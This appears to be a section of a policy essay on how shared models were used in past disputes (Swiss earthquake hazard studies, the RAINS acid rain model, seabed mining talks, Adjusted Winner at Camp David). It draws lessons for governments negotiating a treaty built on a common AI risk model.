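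Swiss power companies sponsored PEGASOS, a study of earthquake hazard at their plants that ended in 2004. Klügel (2005), in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, criticised how the study applied the SSHAC process, and Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, defended it. The companies then paid for a second study to refine the first, with separate teams for earthquake sources, ground motion and the soil response at each plant.

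In its review of the second study, the Swiss nuclear safety inspectorate (ENSI 2015) found the models of ground movement and soil usable but rejected the model of earthquake sources, and with it the final hazard figures. The project had expected its revisions to the source model to make little difference. It became clear only in 2013, two years after the source experts had finished their work, that the revisions lowered the hazard significantly. ENSI objected that the project never went back to those experts.

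The project's technical leaders called the criticisms unfounded. In *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015) list workshops and meetings from 2008 onwards at which the experts discussed the main change, a new earthquake catalogue that converted magnitudes differently. They also say the experts received extensive calculations showing how their choices affected the hazard.

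The two sides disagreed about what a merged distribution should represent. According to Abrahamson and Coppersmith, ENSI expected each of the four source teams to represent the view of the whole scientific community, and saw it as a failure when some of the teams' estimates of the largest possible earthquake barely overlapped. They reply that the process never required this. NRC guidance from 2012 had replaced the idea of a community view with "technically defensible interpretations", partly because people thought the older wording called for an opinion poll. ENSI had considered the 2012 guidance but treated the original 1997 guidance as the official standard.

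Both sides had accepted the SSHAC process but still disagreed about what it required, including what the reviewers' job was. Abrahamson and Coppersmith thought ENSI should judge how well the experts had justified their choices, not suggest different ones. A treaty would at least have to say which version of its merging procedure applies and who interprets it.

ENSI then replaced the rejected part with a source model from the Swiss Seismological Service and found that this combination gave a higher hazard than either the companies' complete model or the Service's. Abrahamson and Coppersmith had cited the similar results of those two complete models as evidence that their own was sound.

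A treaty body that took each part of its world model from a different government could get a surprise like the one in the grid controller example, where mixing parts of A's and B's models gave a higher risk than either model alone.

In May 2016, after answering the companies' comments on a draft order, ENSI (2016) required them to use the combined model. Klügel (2016), in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA*, writes that the scientists had worked completely independently of the companies that sponsored them. Their independence did not settle the argument. ENSI could settle it because Swiss regulation gives it the final decision, whereas A and B have no regulator above them.

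Earthquake experts also have better evidence than AI experts would. Small earthquakes are common around Basel, but historical records contain only one moderate-to-large earthquake there, in 1356. The source teams therefore had to judge how well they could predict the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones. Governments that tried to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from near misses would face the same difficulty, without even one large event to learn from.

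### Acid rain and the RAINS model

RAINS is a model of air pollution in Europe from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. It originally dealt with sulphur. *Acidification in Europe*, by Alcamo, Hordijk and Mäkelä, describes linked models of sulphur emissions, the cost of reducing them, the movement of sulphur through the atmosphere and its effects on soil, lakes and forests. RAINS ran on a personal computer, and users could compare scenarios.

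In 1985, 21 countries signed Europe's first agreement on sulphur, a protocol requiring a 30% cut by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without an integrated model. Proposing the same percentage for every country did not require one, but working out a different cut for each is much harder, because sulphur crosses borders, some soils tolerate more of it than others, and the cost of removing it varies.

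The UN Economic Commission for Europe chose RAINS to support the next round of talks, which led to the Oslo Protocol of 1994. According to IIASA, the negotiators used the model in its "optimization" mode, in which a user sets an environmental goal and the model searches for the cheapest way to reach it. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* calls RAINS the first computer model placed at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, and credits it with keeping negotiators from getting lost in scientific details. IIASA built the model, so it is not a neutral judge, but governments kept using RAINS for a broader agreement in 1999, which suggests they found it helpful.

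It is less clear how far the commitments of 1994 departed from the model's cheapest plan. Nobody could force a government to follow that plan, and some governments would have had reason not to. Suppose two countries pollute the same lake equally and must remove 100,000 tonnes of sulphur between them. Removing a tonne costs 200 in the first country and 500 in the second. Under the cheapest plan, the first country removes all of it for 20 million and the second pays nothing. An equal split would cost the first country 10 million and the second 25 million.

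The cheapest plan saves 15 million overall but doubles the first country's bill. A government can accept every figure in a damage forecast and still object to paying. Yet Hordijk and Amann (2007), who each led work on RAINS, describe a common view among applied scientists that a convincing forecast should be enough to make governments cut emissions. Negotiators using RAINS still had to decide how to share the costs and what to do about uncertainty.

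Governments also came to the talks with unequal expertise. Countries already worried about acid rain had the technology, models and know-how, and they took the lead. Others, such as Spain, mostly followed and tended to see the resulting policy as a constraint. In talks on AI, the leading countries would be those with the strongest AI companies, and their rivals might suspect that the world model served those companies' interests.

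Acid rain was an easier problem for a shared model than AI is. A European monitoring programme was already collecting data on sulphur emissions, so governments had measurements to compare with the model's figures. The damage built up gradually, which gave them time to correct mistakes, whereas a flaw in a model of an AI system might go unnoticed until a catastrophe that the model had failed to predict. A country that cut its sulphur emissions also did not give its rivals a military advantage.

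### Seabed mining and the law of the sea

In the 1970s, a United Nations conference tried to settle who should profit from manganese nodules, lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Some countries wanted to mine them, some to prevent or delay mining, and some to get a share of the proceeds. The delegates had to agree on what mining companies would pay, although nobody knew how profitable the industry would be.

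In 1978, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a cost model of deep-ocean mining, of the kind that lets delegates estimate how a proposed fee or profit share would affect a mining company. By August 1979, the American delegation had written an analysis of one "mixed" payment system, and the negotiation scholar James Sebenius had co-written an informal conference paper on a Norwegian proposal.

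*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four cases in which models were used in complex negotiations. Sebenius argues that a model can do some of a mediator's work if it appears independent and credible. People can use it to learn about the problem, set the agenda and find deals that benefit everyone. It also lets negotiators leave an entrenched position because the analysis convinced them, rather than as a concession to their opponents. A might therefore find it easier to lower its 1.9% figure after a joint simulation than after a speech by B's ambassador.

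Sebenius also thinks models can help parties reach agreements that take advantage of their differences. For example, suppose a mining company puts the chance of high profits at 20%, while the countries that would receive its payments put it at 80%. The company could pay a fixed fee of 100 million, or pay 200 million only if profits are high. The company expects the second arrangement to cost it 40 million, and the countries expect to receive 160 million, so both sides prefer it.

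If both sides care only about average payments, this is a pure bet and would fail the no-betting test described earlier. But the company may also want to avoid a large fee in a bad year, and then the arrangement also shares risk. Negotiators can use a model to find such deals, but its output won't show whether a deal is a pure bet or also shares risk.

The United States and other developed countries refused to join the conference's 1982 convention because of its rules on mining the nodules. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant where basic values clash. The delegates could not use a better estimate of mining costs to decide whether the nodules belonged to everyone or to whoever could reach them.

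Seabed mining resembles advanced AI in that the delegates were trying to regulate an industry with almost no track record, but the stakes were mostly commercial. If the cost model had been wrong, companies would have lost money or poorer countries would have received too little. Later negotiators could have changed the payments.

### Bargaining solutions in disputes between states

No state appears to have settled a dispute with another by applying a formal bargaining solution, but scholars have worked out what such a method might have recommended. Brams and Togman (1996), in *Camp David*, apply a procedure called Adjusted Winner to the 1978 agreement between Egypt and Israel. Each side divides 100 points among the disputed issues according to how much it cares about them. The procedure then divides the issues so that each side receives the same total by its own points, at least 50, and no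 other settlement would be better for both.

Suppose A and B must divide control over three parts of a joint AI project:

| Issue | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 60 | 30 |
| Monitoring system | 30 | 50 |
| Inspectorate | 10 | 20 |

Each issue first goes to the government that values it more, so A gets the data centre, worth 60 points, and B gets the other two, worth 70. B then gives up part of an issue until the totals are equal, starting with the one on which its points are closest to A's in proportion. This is the monitoring system. If B gives up a share t, the totals are equal when

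60 + 30t = 70 − 50t

so t is one eighth, and each government ends up with 63.75 points. If failing to agree is worth nothing to either side, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the same result.

Egypt and Israel never assigned any points, so anyone who applies Adjusted Winner to Camp David has to guess them. The study can therefore show that the method was available, but not that the two governments would have reported their priorities honestly or accepted the outcome. Brams also applied the method to the South China Sea, in a collection edited by Sisk (1999). It is even less clear how it would work for AI safety, because although governments can share the cost of a monitoring system, one eighth of the authority to switch off an AI system may be worthless in an emergency.

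### What acceptance depended on

The people who built these models needed some reputation for independence. IIASA was an international institute, while MIT was a university in a country with a large stake in seabed mining. Experience with computer models in negotiations suggests that every party must accept the use of the models, understand them at some level and feel some ownership of the process. This favours building the model together over inviting delegates to inspect a finished one.

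Access to the acid rain model was fairly easy to arrange, since a delegation could run it on a personal computer. A world model for a powerful AI system may be too large to run that way and too sensitive to share. For example, a realistic model of how a power grid fails would help anyone who wanted to attack the grid.

The freedom to depart from a model's output probably mattered most. Governments could use RAINS in the talks without settling every doubt about it, because they could still bargain over their own commitments afterwards. The Swiss power companies had no such freedom once ENSI issued its order, and the argument over the Swiss study extended to details such as the conversion between two magnitude scales. If a treaty makes deployment depend on the merged model's risk estimate being below 1.5%, A and B will have strong reason to dispute the model in the same detail.
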